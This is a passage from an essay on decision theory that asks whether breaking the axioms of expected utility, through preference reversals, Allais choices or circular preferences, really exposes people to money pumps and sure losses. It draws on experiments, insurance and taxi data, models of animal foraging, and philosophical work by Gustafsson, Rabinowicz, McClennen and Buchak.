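Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided each method's error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group, so a ratio of 1 means the method lost nothing by being trained elsewhere. The random forest often did well in a new group, but it could also do badly. The middle 90% of its ratios ran from 1.02 to 6.42, compared with 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory.

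The machine-learning methods predicted well for new people but poorly for new lotteries. Thirty of the groups came from a study that used almost the same lotteries in 30 countries, and when Andrews and colleagues used only those groups, the economic theories had little or no advantage. So even if the random forest was flexible enough to learn the quirks of one group of people, that can't fully explain its poor predictions for other groups.

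A simplified version of an example from the paper shows why. Suppose each method is trained only on the fact that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. It must then predict the value of a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11. Expected utility, with the curvature of the utility function estimated from the first lottery, predicts a little under $11. A decision tree trained on the same fact predicts $3, even though the second lottery pays at least $10. The same problem appeared in the real data. When all the training lotteries had the same pair of prizes, the random forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's on average, compared with about 1.4 times in the other cases.

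So the argument from portability has some support, at least when the new setting involves new kinds of options and there is little data to learn from. The advantage was smaller when the methods could learn from three groups instead of one. But portability is no reason to prefer expected utility to prospect theory, which also transferred well despite having more parameters. And every group in this study valued lotteries with stated odds, so we can't tell from the results whether either theory would carry over to choices about pensions or careers.

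### What one parameter adds

Expected utility's score of 11% in the Zurich experiment depends on the naive rule used for comparison, which predicts the average payout. That rule already assumes that people multiply prizes by probabilities. Einsiedler reanalysed the 25 lotteries over gains with a cruder rule, which ignores the odds and predicts the midpoint between the two prizes. Against this rule, the average payout is 49% complete, expected utility 62% and prospect theory 97%. Most of expected utility's success therefore comes from weighting prizes by their probabilities, as the average payout also does. The curvature of the utility function, its one free parameter, adds about 12 percentage points.

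Prospect theory has three free parameters for these lotteries, so it might lead because it can fit anything. *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* raises the same possibility about prospect theory's score of 95%. To measure flexibility, Einsiedler generated arbitrary sets of answers and checked how closely each theory could match them. On her scale, where 0 means that a theory can match any answers, prospect theory scores 0.14 and expected utility 0.34, so prospect theory does rule out less.

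Prospect theory still leads when neither theory is fitted to the Zurich answers. When Einsiedler instead took plausible parameter values from earlier research, prospect theory was 64% complete on average and expected utility was 52% complete. Someone predicting a new group's answers in advance would therefore still do better with prospect theory, though its lead would shrink from 36 percentage points to 12.

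All these scores are for predicting the average answer. When Einsiedler tried to predict the answers of individual students, expected utility did worse than a rule that used no information about the person. Its single parameter is therefore best seen as a rough measure of a group's caution. That parameter, together with the odds and the prizes, is enough to predict which of two gambles most people will choose in many ordinary problems, but it can't capture how people treat likely and unlikely prizes differently.

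## Do stakes, experience and competition make choices more consistent?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who faced an unfamiliar task once, with little money at stake. Many economists expect people to choose more consistently when they make a choice often and with their own money. They argue that inconsistent choices lose money, so people learn to stop making them, and those who learn outcompete those who don't. By the same argument, animals that choose inconsistently have fewer offspring, so natural selection favors consistent choices even without learning.

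Stakes, experience and competition can make choices more consistent only if an inconsistency leads to an actual loss. For learning to remove the inconsistency, the person must also notice the loss and trace it to the right cause. This is easy when someone loses $2 within a minute of a silly trade, but a person who overpays for insurance for thirty years may never find out.

### Running money pumps on people

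The best-known experiments on this use two bets that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic devised in 1971:

- Safer bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- Riskier bet: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, an inconsistency known as preference reversal. Suppose a woman prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $3, but prefers the safer one. An experimenter who holds her to these answers can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and then buy the safer one back for $3. She again has no bet, but is $2 poorer.

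Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put participants through losing trades like these. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, report that the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 in a group limited to two such trades. In a group with no limit, it fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. Participants also avoided the same mistake with new pairs of bets. In a 2003 experiment by Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. What participants learned also made their answers to hypothetical questions about experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear, more consistent.

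People can become more consistent within minutes if someone makes them pay for each mistake. But this rarely happens outside a laboratory, according to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007). Ordinary people mostly meet obvious money pumps in confidence tricks, and they probably avoid those by ignoring strangers' offers, without having to make their preferences more consistent.

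Markets also penalize some mistakes, but not all. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth $5 to a man, but he bids $8 for it in an auction where all winners pay the same market price. If the price is $6, he buys the ticket and regrets it. If the price is $4, he is glad he bought it, and if it is $10, he doesn't buy it. He would learn that his bid was too high only if the price were $6.

When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without a money pump, the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with practice, but preference reversals did not fade. Other researchers had seen reversals fade in repeated auctions, but some of that apparent learning may have been imitation. People who are unsure what an item is worth tend to move their bids towards the last price they saw. In many of these auctions the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is higher than most people's bids, so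 bids drift upwards. When people are selling, the same process lowers their asking prices. Buying and selling prices can therefore converge even if nobody has worked out what the item is worth to them.

### What traders learn

The gap between buying and selling prices is one sign of the endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because you own it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List tested for this effect at a show where collectors trade sports cards. He gave each participant one of two collectibles and then offered to exchange it for the other. Because he assigned the items at random, about half of the participants should have wanted to swap. Nearly half of the professional dealers swapped, but less than a quarter of the other visitors did. Frequent traders among the visitors behaved much like the dealers.

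List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, found a similar pattern with mugs and candy bars, which card collectors don't normally trade. Inexperienced people behaved as prospect theory predicts, while very experienced people behaved largely as standard theory predicts. The main difference was that experienced traders were more willing to trade away what they had.

Perhaps trading teaches people to ignore ownership, or perhaps people who hate giving things up don't become traders. It is also unclear what the traders have learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish between being unsure which of two goods you want and being unsure about trading itself, perhaps because you suspect a trick. In their experiment, some participants first went through rounds in which they lost their item unless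 they exchanged it. Afterwards, they no longer tended to keep whatever they were given, while participants who had been free to avoid trading still did. If a few forced trades can have the same effect as years of trading at card shows, that experience may mostly make people less wary of trading.

A GARP test comes closer to measuring consistency in general. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, gave the chips-and-juice test to young people aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall. Of those who took part in the sportscard market there, 66% passed, compared with 34% of those just visiting the mall. To find out whether the market had caused the difference, they gave some of the visitors, chosen by time of day, about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to trade. They repeated the test seven months later with gum and candy bars.

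Participants who had received cards and traded them averaged 2.85 violations, compared with 3.78 for those who had received none and stayed out of the market. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. List and Millimet report stronger effects after statistical adjustments, but only 104 of the original 277 participants came back, so the experiment is weak evidence that trading made anyone more consistent.

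They also set up markets in which all the buyers were children who had failed the GARP test. Within a few rounds, prices still settled near the level that standard theory predicts, but sellers took more of the gains from trade than when the buyers were experienced and consistent. Market prices can therefore look rational even when inconsistent people are getting a worse deal.

### When the stakes are high

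Paying people real money reduces preference reversals in many experiments but doesn't reliably remove them. Much larger sums don't guarantee consistency either. Thierry Post and colleagues, in *Deal or No Deal?* (2008), studied contestants on a television game show whose Dutch version had a top prize of €5 million. Contestants who had just been very unlucky or very lucky took more risks than others, even though past luck shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the prizes still available.

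Health insurance is a better test, because the sums matter to a household and employees choose again every year. Some plans are worse than others from the same employer. Suppose two plans cover the same treatments, but one has a $1,000 deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does), while the other has a $500 deductible and costs $600 more a year in premiums. The second plan leaves the employee at least $100 worse off whatever happens, because the lower deductible can save at most $500. Nobody who understands the plans and prefers more money to less should choose it, however much they fear illness.

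In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor found that people do choose such plans. They examined the choices of 23,894 employees at a large American firm, where nearly every plan with a lower deductible was worse than an otherwise identical plan with a high one. Most employees chose one of these dominated plans, and the extra spending came to 24% of their premiums. Lower-paid employees were more likely to choose one. Most people didn't switch to a better plan the next year. In follow-up experiments, people made similar choices from much shorter menus, so the long menu wasn't the main problem.

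Other firms also offer dominated plans. Liu and Sydnor's *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (2022) studied firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan, and estimates that the high-deductible plan financially dominates the other at roughly half of them, with expected savings typically over $500 a year. People make a comparable mistake with pensions. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024), which studies both kinds of choice at a large public university, cites earlier evidence that many employees save too little to get their employer's full matching contribution.

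People don't learn from this because the yearly loss, though much larger than the losses in the money-pump experiments, is much harder to see. An employee with a low deductible sees smaller medical bills and never sees what she would have paid under the other plan. She may even feel that she chose well, because the insurer started paying early.

Homeowners get even less feedback on their choice of insurance. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010), Sydnor found that customers who chose a $500 deductible over a $1,000 one typically paid about $100 a year more. Fewer than 5% made a claim in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average.

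This cover isn't dominated, because someone whose house floods that year ends up $400 better off than without it. Expected utility could explain the purchase only if a customer this afraid of losing $500 were also absurdly afraid of larger risks, which is the problem Rabin found with small bets. In prospect theory, people overweight small chances, so they would buy the cover without such extreme fears.

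### Taxi drivers and better data

Some anomalies shrink when researchers get better data. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Colin Camerer and colleagues studied drivers who could choose when to end their shifts. The drivers seemed to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Camerer and colleagues suggested that many drivers went home once they had reached an income target for the day.

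When hourly pay varies from day to day, a driver who works to a daily income target earns less than he could for the same hours. Suppose his target is $240, and he can earn $20 an hour today and $30 an hour tomorrow. He will work 12 hours today and 8 tomorrow, and earn $480. If he worked 10 hours each day, he would earn $500, and if he worked 8 hours today and 12 tomorrow, he would earn $520.

But the pattern is hard to measure. Researchers calculate a driver's hourly earnings by dividing his income by his hours. If he writes down two hours too many on his trip sheet, the day looks both longer and worse paid than it was. Such errors can make drivers appear to work toward a target even if they don't. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day, but had only a limited number of paper records.

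Henry Farber's later study, *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), used electronic records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, and few worked much less. Among new drivers, those who responded least to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon got better at working longer when earnings were higher. The data therefore show both learning and selection, in a job where people face the same decision every day and can compare one day's takings with the next.

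In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Neil Thakral and Linh Tô used similar records and found that money earned late in a shift makes drivers more likely to stop, while money earned early has little effect. A driver may still have something like a target, but one that adjusts during the day. That is a much smaller departure from standard theory than the one Camerer and colleagues reported.

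### Why exploiters may not appear

Arkes and colleagues found little evidence that people lose money because others exploit their inconsistent preferences. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and transitivity showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether people lost money as a result. In all four, the losses or the reversals shrank once the experimenters exploited the inconsistencies.

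They conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence is costly, or that people fail to learn when it is. This is a fair description of the literature, but most of the articles didn't test for costs, and four experiments are weak evidence that incoherence is harmless.

A better reason to doubt the link between coherence and money is that a consistent ranking can still be foolish, like that of an employee who always chooses the lowest deductible, however high the premium. Arkes and colleagues give a more serious example. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, has coherent beliefs. By one estimate, similar beliefs in the South African government led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and a 99.9% chance that it does is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more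 than 100%, but would have approved antiretroviral drugs.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked for evidence that inconsistent beliefs harmed men deciding whether to have a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, and found none. But the men's beliefs about the test's pros and cons didn't explain their decisions at all. Inconsistent beliefs can't do much damage when people don't act on them, so we can learn little from the study about people who do.

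Competition can also protect inconsistent people. Suppose a woman has circular preferences over three paintings and would pay $1 for each swap. A lone dealer could take $3 from her every time she went round the circle. If a second dealer offers the same swaps for 50 cents, the two will undercut each other until the fee barely covers their costs. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv proved a result of this kind in *Safety in Markets* (2007). In their model of a competitive economy, consumers' tastes can change over time and they can mispredict their own behavior. Even so, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with, though a monopolist could still exploit her.

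If that is right, competition weakens the pressure that was supposed to make people consistent. The woman with the paintings, for example, never learns that her preferences are circular because she doesn't lose money.

The result depends on people being able to see what they are paying. In *Shrouded Attributes* (2006), Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explain why competitors may not warn customers about hidden costs, such as expensive ink for a cheap printer. If a rival advertised that the ink was overpriced, customers who understood this could still buy the cheap printer and save on ink. The rival would have paid to educate them without winning their business, so the hidden cost can survive despite competition.

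Liu and Sydnor suggest that employers may create dominated health plans without meaning to exploit anyone. People who expect large medical bills tend to prefer low deductibles, which makes low-deductible plans expensive to run. If the employer passes the difference in average cost on to employees, the extra premium for a low-deductible plan can exceed the reduction in the deductible. Employees who overpay for such a plan are partly subsidising their colleagues.

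### When selection favours choices that look inconsistent

Natural selection can favour inconsistent choices, even though it might seem to put more pressure on animals to be consistent than a market puts on people, since an animal that wastes food leaves fewer descendants. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that an animal that gets food as fast as possible may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because the options in front of it can be a sign of what food it will find next.

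Suppose a bird eats seeds of three sizes. A large seed gives 10 units of energy and takes four minutes to eat, a medium seed gives 7 units and takes two minutes, and a small seed gives 5 units and takes one minute. The bird then looks for other food, and finds 1 unit a minute in a poor patch or 2 in a rich one. Suppose also that large and small seeds appear together only in rich patches, while large and medium seeds, or medium and small seeds, appear together only in poor patches.

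| Seeds on offer | Patch | Energy after four minutes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large or medium | Poor | Large 10, medium 7 + 2 = 9 | Large |
| Medium or small | Poor | Medium 7 + 2 = 9, small 5 + 3 = 8 | Medium |
| Small or large | Rich | Small 5 + 6 = 11, large 10 | Small |

The bird prefers large to medium, medium to small, and small to large. No utility function over seeds fits these choices, but each one gets the bird as much energy as possible over the four minutes, including from whatever it finds after the seed. Once we count "a small seed in a rich patch" and "a small seed in a poor patch" as different outcomes, the bird's preferences are no longer circular.

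*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), by Houston, McNamara and Mark Steer, presents an earlier model that produces circular choices in a similar way. An animal's best choice depends on its energy reserves and on the options it can expect later, and both can differ from one pair of options to another.

These models make it harder to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal is breaking the axioms. They don't show that natural selection favours breaking them when we describe the outcomes correctly. But splitting outcomes could explain away any inconsistency, as it could have with Maya's shopping, so biologists need to state in advance what the animal should be maximising and then test the predictions that follow. For example, if the explanation is right, birds that grew up where the pairs of seeds carried no information shouldn't choose in circles.

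A bird whose habit suited its old surroundings may keep that habit in a laboratory, where no other food follows the seed. There its choices really are inconsistent and make it lose energy. It evolved a rule that worked on average where its ancestors lived. Similarly, Omohundro's bird attacked its reflection in a car bumper because its species had not evolved around car bumpers.

Natural selection can even favour tossing a coin, which never leaves an expected-utility maximiser better off. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan made this point in 1982. Suppose a desert plant's seeds can either sprout or wait a year. A seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry year, while a seed that waits survives as one seed either way. If wet and dry years are equally likely, a sprouting seed leaves two seeds on average and a waiting seed leaves one, so a seed that maximised its expected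 number of offspring would always sprout.

A lineage would die out in the first dry year if every seed sprouted, and it would never grow if every seed waited. But if each seed sprouts with a probability of one half, the lineage multiplies by about 2.5 in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one, or 1.25 over the two years. Randomising spreads the lineage's risk, even though it looks pointless for any single seed. Over many years, the lineages that remain will be those with the highest average logarithm of yearly growth. This average is an expected utility for the lineage, but no individual seed is maximising it for itself.

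## Does breaking the axioms lead to a sure loss?

The first premise of the coherence argument is that an incoherent agent is liable to follow dominated strategies. This requires only that some possible series of choices would leave the agent worse off, by its own standards, than it needed to be, even if exploiters are uncommon. Writers on AI risk often present this premise as something mathematicians have proved. Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities, and Yudkowsky's essay refers readers to Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem for professional versions of its examples.

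### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing in it about losses, so whether breaking one of their four axioms harms someone is a separate question.

Savage's theorem of 1954 is more ambitious, deriving both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts with uncertain results. Savage assumed that these preferences are complete and transitive, obey the sure-thing principle, and meet some more technical conditions. Like the earlier theorem, his doesn't show that someone who breaks these conditions will lose anything.

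Cox's theorem is only about beliefs and places no restrictions on preferences. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked what rules we should follow if we measure degrees of belief with numbers. He assumed, roughly, that your belief in "not A" depends only on your belief in A, and that your belief in "A and B" depends only on your belief in A and your belief in B given A. He concluded that the numbers must obey the laws of probability, perhaps after rescaling.

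Dutch book theorems do involve a sure loss. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, so he spends $1.20 to get $1. If a person will buy or sell any bet at the price that matches his degree of belief, someone can offer him a set of bets that is sure to lose money if and only if his beliefs break the laws of probability. A similar theorem covers how people should revise their beliefs when they learn something. But a man whose beliefs pass both tests can still make Allais's choices, because Allais states the odds and he needn't misjudge them.

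The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. Suppose a doctor has a test for an infection that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is infected. She can choose among four policies:

| Policy | Chance of the right decision if the patient is infected | Chance of the right decision if not |
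|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 80% | 80% |
| Do the opposite of what the test suggests | 20% | 20% |
| Always treat | 100% | 0% |
| Never treat | 0% | 100% |

Doing the opposite of what the test indicates is dominated, because following the test is better for both kinds of patient. Each of the other three policies is best given some beliefs the doctor might have. A doctor who cares only about making the right decision should always treat if she was at least 80% sure of an infection before the test, never treat if she was at most 20% sure, and otherwise follow the test. Wald's theorem generalises this. Roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world.

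But Wald began with a score for every action in every state, and he judged a policy in each state by its average score over the possible test results. This assumes that the agent can rank all the outcomes. It also assumes that she averages scores when the odds are known, which an Allais chooser doesn't do.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley concluded that none of these theorems states that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Some readers replied that he had attacked a definition of his own. They used "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, you have that kind of consistency", and one thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem obviously counted. Thornley answered that the label doesn't matter, because whichever kinds of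 behaviour and consistency we choose, either no such theorem exists or the theorem doesn't support the coherence argument. The Dutch book theorem, for instance, fits the loose definition well but doesn't help show that an agent's preferences must satisfy independence.

Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, and his critics' use of the term doesn't show that breaking the axioms can lead to a sure loss. We need money-pump arguments, which try to show this for each axiom. These arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent makes a series of choices. We could write the assumptions into a theorem, but we would still have to ask whether they are true.

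### Three contracts and a dollar a trade

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a story from 1955 about an academic whose preferences form a cycle. She can have one of three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two jobs are one rank apart, she prefers the higher rank because the difference in pay is small. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because $1,000 is too much to give up.

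Suppose the dean has already given her the contract for the full professorship and, like the woman with the three paintings, she will pay $1 to swap what she has for something she prefers. She swaps the full professorship for the assistant one, then that for the associate one, and then that for the full one again. She ends up with the contract she started with and has lost $3.

Her loss depends on more than her circular preferences. Someone has to offer her the trades, and her tastes have to stay the same while she makes them. She must also be willing to pay. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up some amount for it, however tiny. She must not look ahead. And at each step she must compare only the contracts she could still end up with, and ignore how she came to be holding the one she has. Otherwise, when the dean offered the last trade, she might refuse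 to pay for a contract that she could have kept for free. Gustafsson calls this last assumption decision-tree separability. (The tree is a diagram of all the choices she might face.)

If she knows in advance which trades the dean will offer, she can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards from the last one. She would accept the last trade, since she prefers the full professorship to the associate one. Accepting the second trade would therefore lead her back to the full professorship, $3 poorer. She would rather keep the assistant professorship, so she would refuse the second trade. Knowing this, she accepts the first trade, pays $1 and ends up with a job she prefers to the one she had. If she loses money only because the dean knew something she didn't, we can't blame her preferences for the loss.

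Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a pump that foresight can't stop, because the exploiter repeats any offer the agent turns down. Many philosophers had long thought that foresight defeated the money-pump argument. The weakness of this pump is that, to predict what would happen after a refusal, the agent must trust herself to choose sensibly later even if the refusal was a mistake. Someone who has just made a mistake may have good reason to expect more of them.

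A later pump, from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoids this problem. The academic again starts with the full professorship, but now accepting any offer ends the trading:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pays $1 and keeps the full professorship | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She swaps it for the associate professorship | She gets offer 3 |
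| 3 | She swaps it for the assistant professorship | She keeps the full professorship for free |

She accepts the dean's first offer, even though it asks her to pay for what she already has, because she can foresee her later choices. If she reached the third offer, she would accept it, since she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and she would take the associate one. So refusing the first offer would make her an associate professor, and she would rather pay $1 to stay a full professor. Yet she could have kept her contract for nothing by refusing all three offers.

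This argument doesn't require her to trust herself after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. She would then still trust herself to choose rationally at the second offer. Refusing that one can't be rational, because it leads to the assistant professorship, which she likes less than the associate one. So she would accept it. But that leaves her with a job she likes less than the full professorship minus $1, so refusing the first offer can't have been rational.

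The amount can be large. If a one-cent price difference never changes her preferences, however much she has already paid, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the series until she pays over $1,000,000 at the first offer. By my count that takes about 100 million possible offers, and she has to think through all of them, so this version tests her preferences but isn't a practical swindle.

Transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't quite form a circle. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Now suppose A comes with a fee small enough that she still prefers it to B. Since she was indifferent between A and C without the fee, she should prefer C to A with the fee. She then prefers A with the fee to B, B to C, and C to A with the fee. These preferences form a full circle, so the same pump works on her. Gustafsson needs the completeness axiom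 to cover the remaining case, in which the person has no ranking of A and C at all.

One objection is that a money pump doesn't show that preferences are irrational, because a person with perfectly good preferences can lose money too. Suppose a stranger offers you $1, then another $1, and so on without end, but if you never stop accepting, you must give it all back and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth taking, but someone who takes them all loses money. Gustafsson answers that if you expected to accept every later offer, you would refuse the first, so your preferences can't require you to accept them all. This kind of foresight doesn't protect someone with circular preferences from the three offers in the table.

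### Pumping an Allais chooser

Suppose Nora makes the usual choices in Allais's problem, so she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose she also prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

A dealer will draw one of 100 tickets, numbered 1 to 100. Nora starts with the 11% chance of $1 million, which she wins if the ticket is numbered 90 to 100. The dealer offers to replace this with $5 million if the ticket is numbered 91 to 100, and she pays $1 for the swap. The dealer then draws a ticket and tells her only whether its number is 90 or higher. If it isn't, she has won nothing. If it is, she now has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and the dealer offers her a certain $1 million instead. She pays another $1 to swap back.

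| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nora keeps the 11% chance | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Nora swaps, then swaps back | −$1 | $999,998 |

She is worse off whichever ticket comes up, and nobody needed to mislead her about the odds.

Nora can avoid this loss by planning ahead, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. She can see that she would swap back, so the first swap would gain her nothing and cost $1 or $2, and she turns it down. But Gustafsson describes a pump that works on people who plan ahead. This time Nora starts with the 10% chance of $5 million, and knows that if one of the last eleven tickets comes up, the dealer will offer her the certain million and she will accept. Keeping her gamble therefore means having an 11% chance of $1 million, which she likes less. If the dealer offers to cancel the later offer for $1, she will pay. She ends up with her original gamble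 minus $1, although she could have kept it for free by refusing both offers.

Both pumps work only if Nora prefers the certain million to the ten-in-eleven gamble. Many people who make Allais's choices probably do, but Allais never asked about it. A person can prefer Allais's option A (the certain million) to his option B (a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million) without having that preference.

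Gustafsson therefore gives another pump that uses only Allais's own choices. A coin toss will decide what Nora gets. If it lands heads, she gets the 11% chance of $1 million, and the dealer will let her swap it for the 10% chance of $5 million for $2. If it lands tails, she gets B, and can swap it for A, also for $2. She would make either swap. Before the toss, her overall chances without the swaps are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. With the swaps, her chances are the same, but she will be $2 poorer. So if the dealer offers before the toss to call off the swaps for $1, Nora will accept, and will pay $1 for chances she could have had for free by refusing the swaps.

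### Keeping to the plan

The academic and Nora both pay because they expect to give in to later offers. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that they needn't give in. On his view, which he called resolute choice, a rational person can adopt the best plan and carry it out, even when she reaches a decision she would make differently if she had no plan. A resolute Nora keeps her 10% chance of $5 million, refuses the certain million if the dealer offers it, and pays nobody.

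The economist Mark Machina defended a similar way of choosing. He thought that the parts of a decision that are over can still matter, and gave the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them herself. If the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother should clearly give Abigail the treat. But if she ignored the toss because it was over, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again.

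Gustafsson agrees about the mother but thinks the example doesn't help Nora. The mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome for her from "Abigail gets the treat", and an ordinary utility function can give them different numbers. Nora could likewise say that "winning nothing after breaking my plan" is worse than "winning nothing". But if people could divide outcomes freely, they could explain away any inconsistency, including the one in Maya's shopping. Gustafsson would let people treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to care about the difference. In his view, it isn't rational to care for its own sake that you once made a plan, or that you could have had something for free earlier.

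He also asks what happens when Nora has made her plan and the dealer offers her the certain million. If she still prefers the million, all things considered, sticking to the plan means refusing what she most wants. If making the plan changed her preferences, so that she now prefers the gamble, she avoided the loss by giving up the preferences that caused it, which is what proponents of the money-pump argument recommend. If making the plan left her unable to accept the million, she had a way to bind herself that wasn't part of the original problem, and she would turn it down if the price were high enough.

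The economist Peter Hammond had made a similar argument in 1988. He held that a person's choices should depend only on their consequences. If so, she should pick the plan with the best prospects and also treat every later decision as a new one. Nora can't do both, because keeping the gamble is the best plan before the draw, but taking the million is the best new decision after it. The two requirements never conflict for someone who satisfies independence, so Hammond concluded that rational people satisfy it.

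Nora could equally give up one of Hammond's two requirements. A sophisticated chooser gives up on getting the best plan, and a resolute chooser gives up on treating each decision as new. Rabinowicz proposed a mixture of the two in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), called "wise choice", which combines foresight with the possibility of adjusting one's preferences to the plan.

Gustafsson's case against resolve is serious, but it rests on the resolute Nora's reason for refusing the million at the last moment, not on any loss of money. Judged by results, she does very well, because she gets the gamble she wanted from the start and pays no fees. So his argument for independence needs a claim about which reasons count, as well as the claim that a rational person avoids sure losses. People who think that a promise to yourself can be a reason to act will not find his argument conclusive.

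### Paying for the right to care about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak has given the best-developed defence of Allais's choices as rational. Her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) sets out risk-weighted expected utility theory. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For a lottery whose outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the formula is

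u₁ + r(chance of u₂ or better) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the person gives less weight to improvements she might not get, and so more weight to the worst case. The weighting works much as it does in the later version of prospect theory, but Buchak offers it as an account of how a person may reasonably choose.

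Suppose that r(p) = p², and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain million is worth 1 and Lottery B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she chooses the million. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she chooses the chance of $5 million. She has made Allais's choices by following a consistent rule, without misjudging any odds.

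This chooser escapes the first two of Nora's pumps. A 10-in-11 chance of $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her, so she would never swap it for a guaranteed $1 million. But she makes both of Allais's choices, so the pump with the coin toss still works on her. In 2015 the philosopher Rachael Briggs argued more generally that Buchak's theory can lead people to follow dominated strategies in a series of choices.

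A defender of Buchak can accept this and say that the fee is a result of caring about risk. Before the coin toss, this chooser can't rely on herself to refuse the later swaps, so she can't keep the lottery for free just by deciding to. Given what she will do later, paying $1 is better than paying $2. Most of us pay small sums to guard against our own later choices, for instance by putting savings where we can't easily get at them, and we don't conclude that our tastes are defective.

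Gustafsson grants that paying the $1 is reasonable once she has these preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they are the only reason she can't rely on herself. That is a fair answer to the point about reliability, but a less convincing reason to stop caring about risk, because it doesn't compare the occasional fee with what she would lose by choosing gambles in a way that seems wrong to her. Someone who thinks the worst case deserves extra weight might willingly pay a few dollars over a lifetime to keep choosing that way.

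### From "irrational" to "won't happen"

Even if all these replies fail, there is still no money pump for the continuity axiom. A man violates this axiom if he prefers two candy bars to one but wouldn't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. An exploiter can charge him the same fee to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death or a one-in-a-trillion risk. Paying may be foolish, but it lowers his risk of death, so it isn't a sure loss. Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument. Bales concludes that money pumps can't establish all four axioms, though he adds that mathematicians have useful models of agents who satisfy all of them except continuity.

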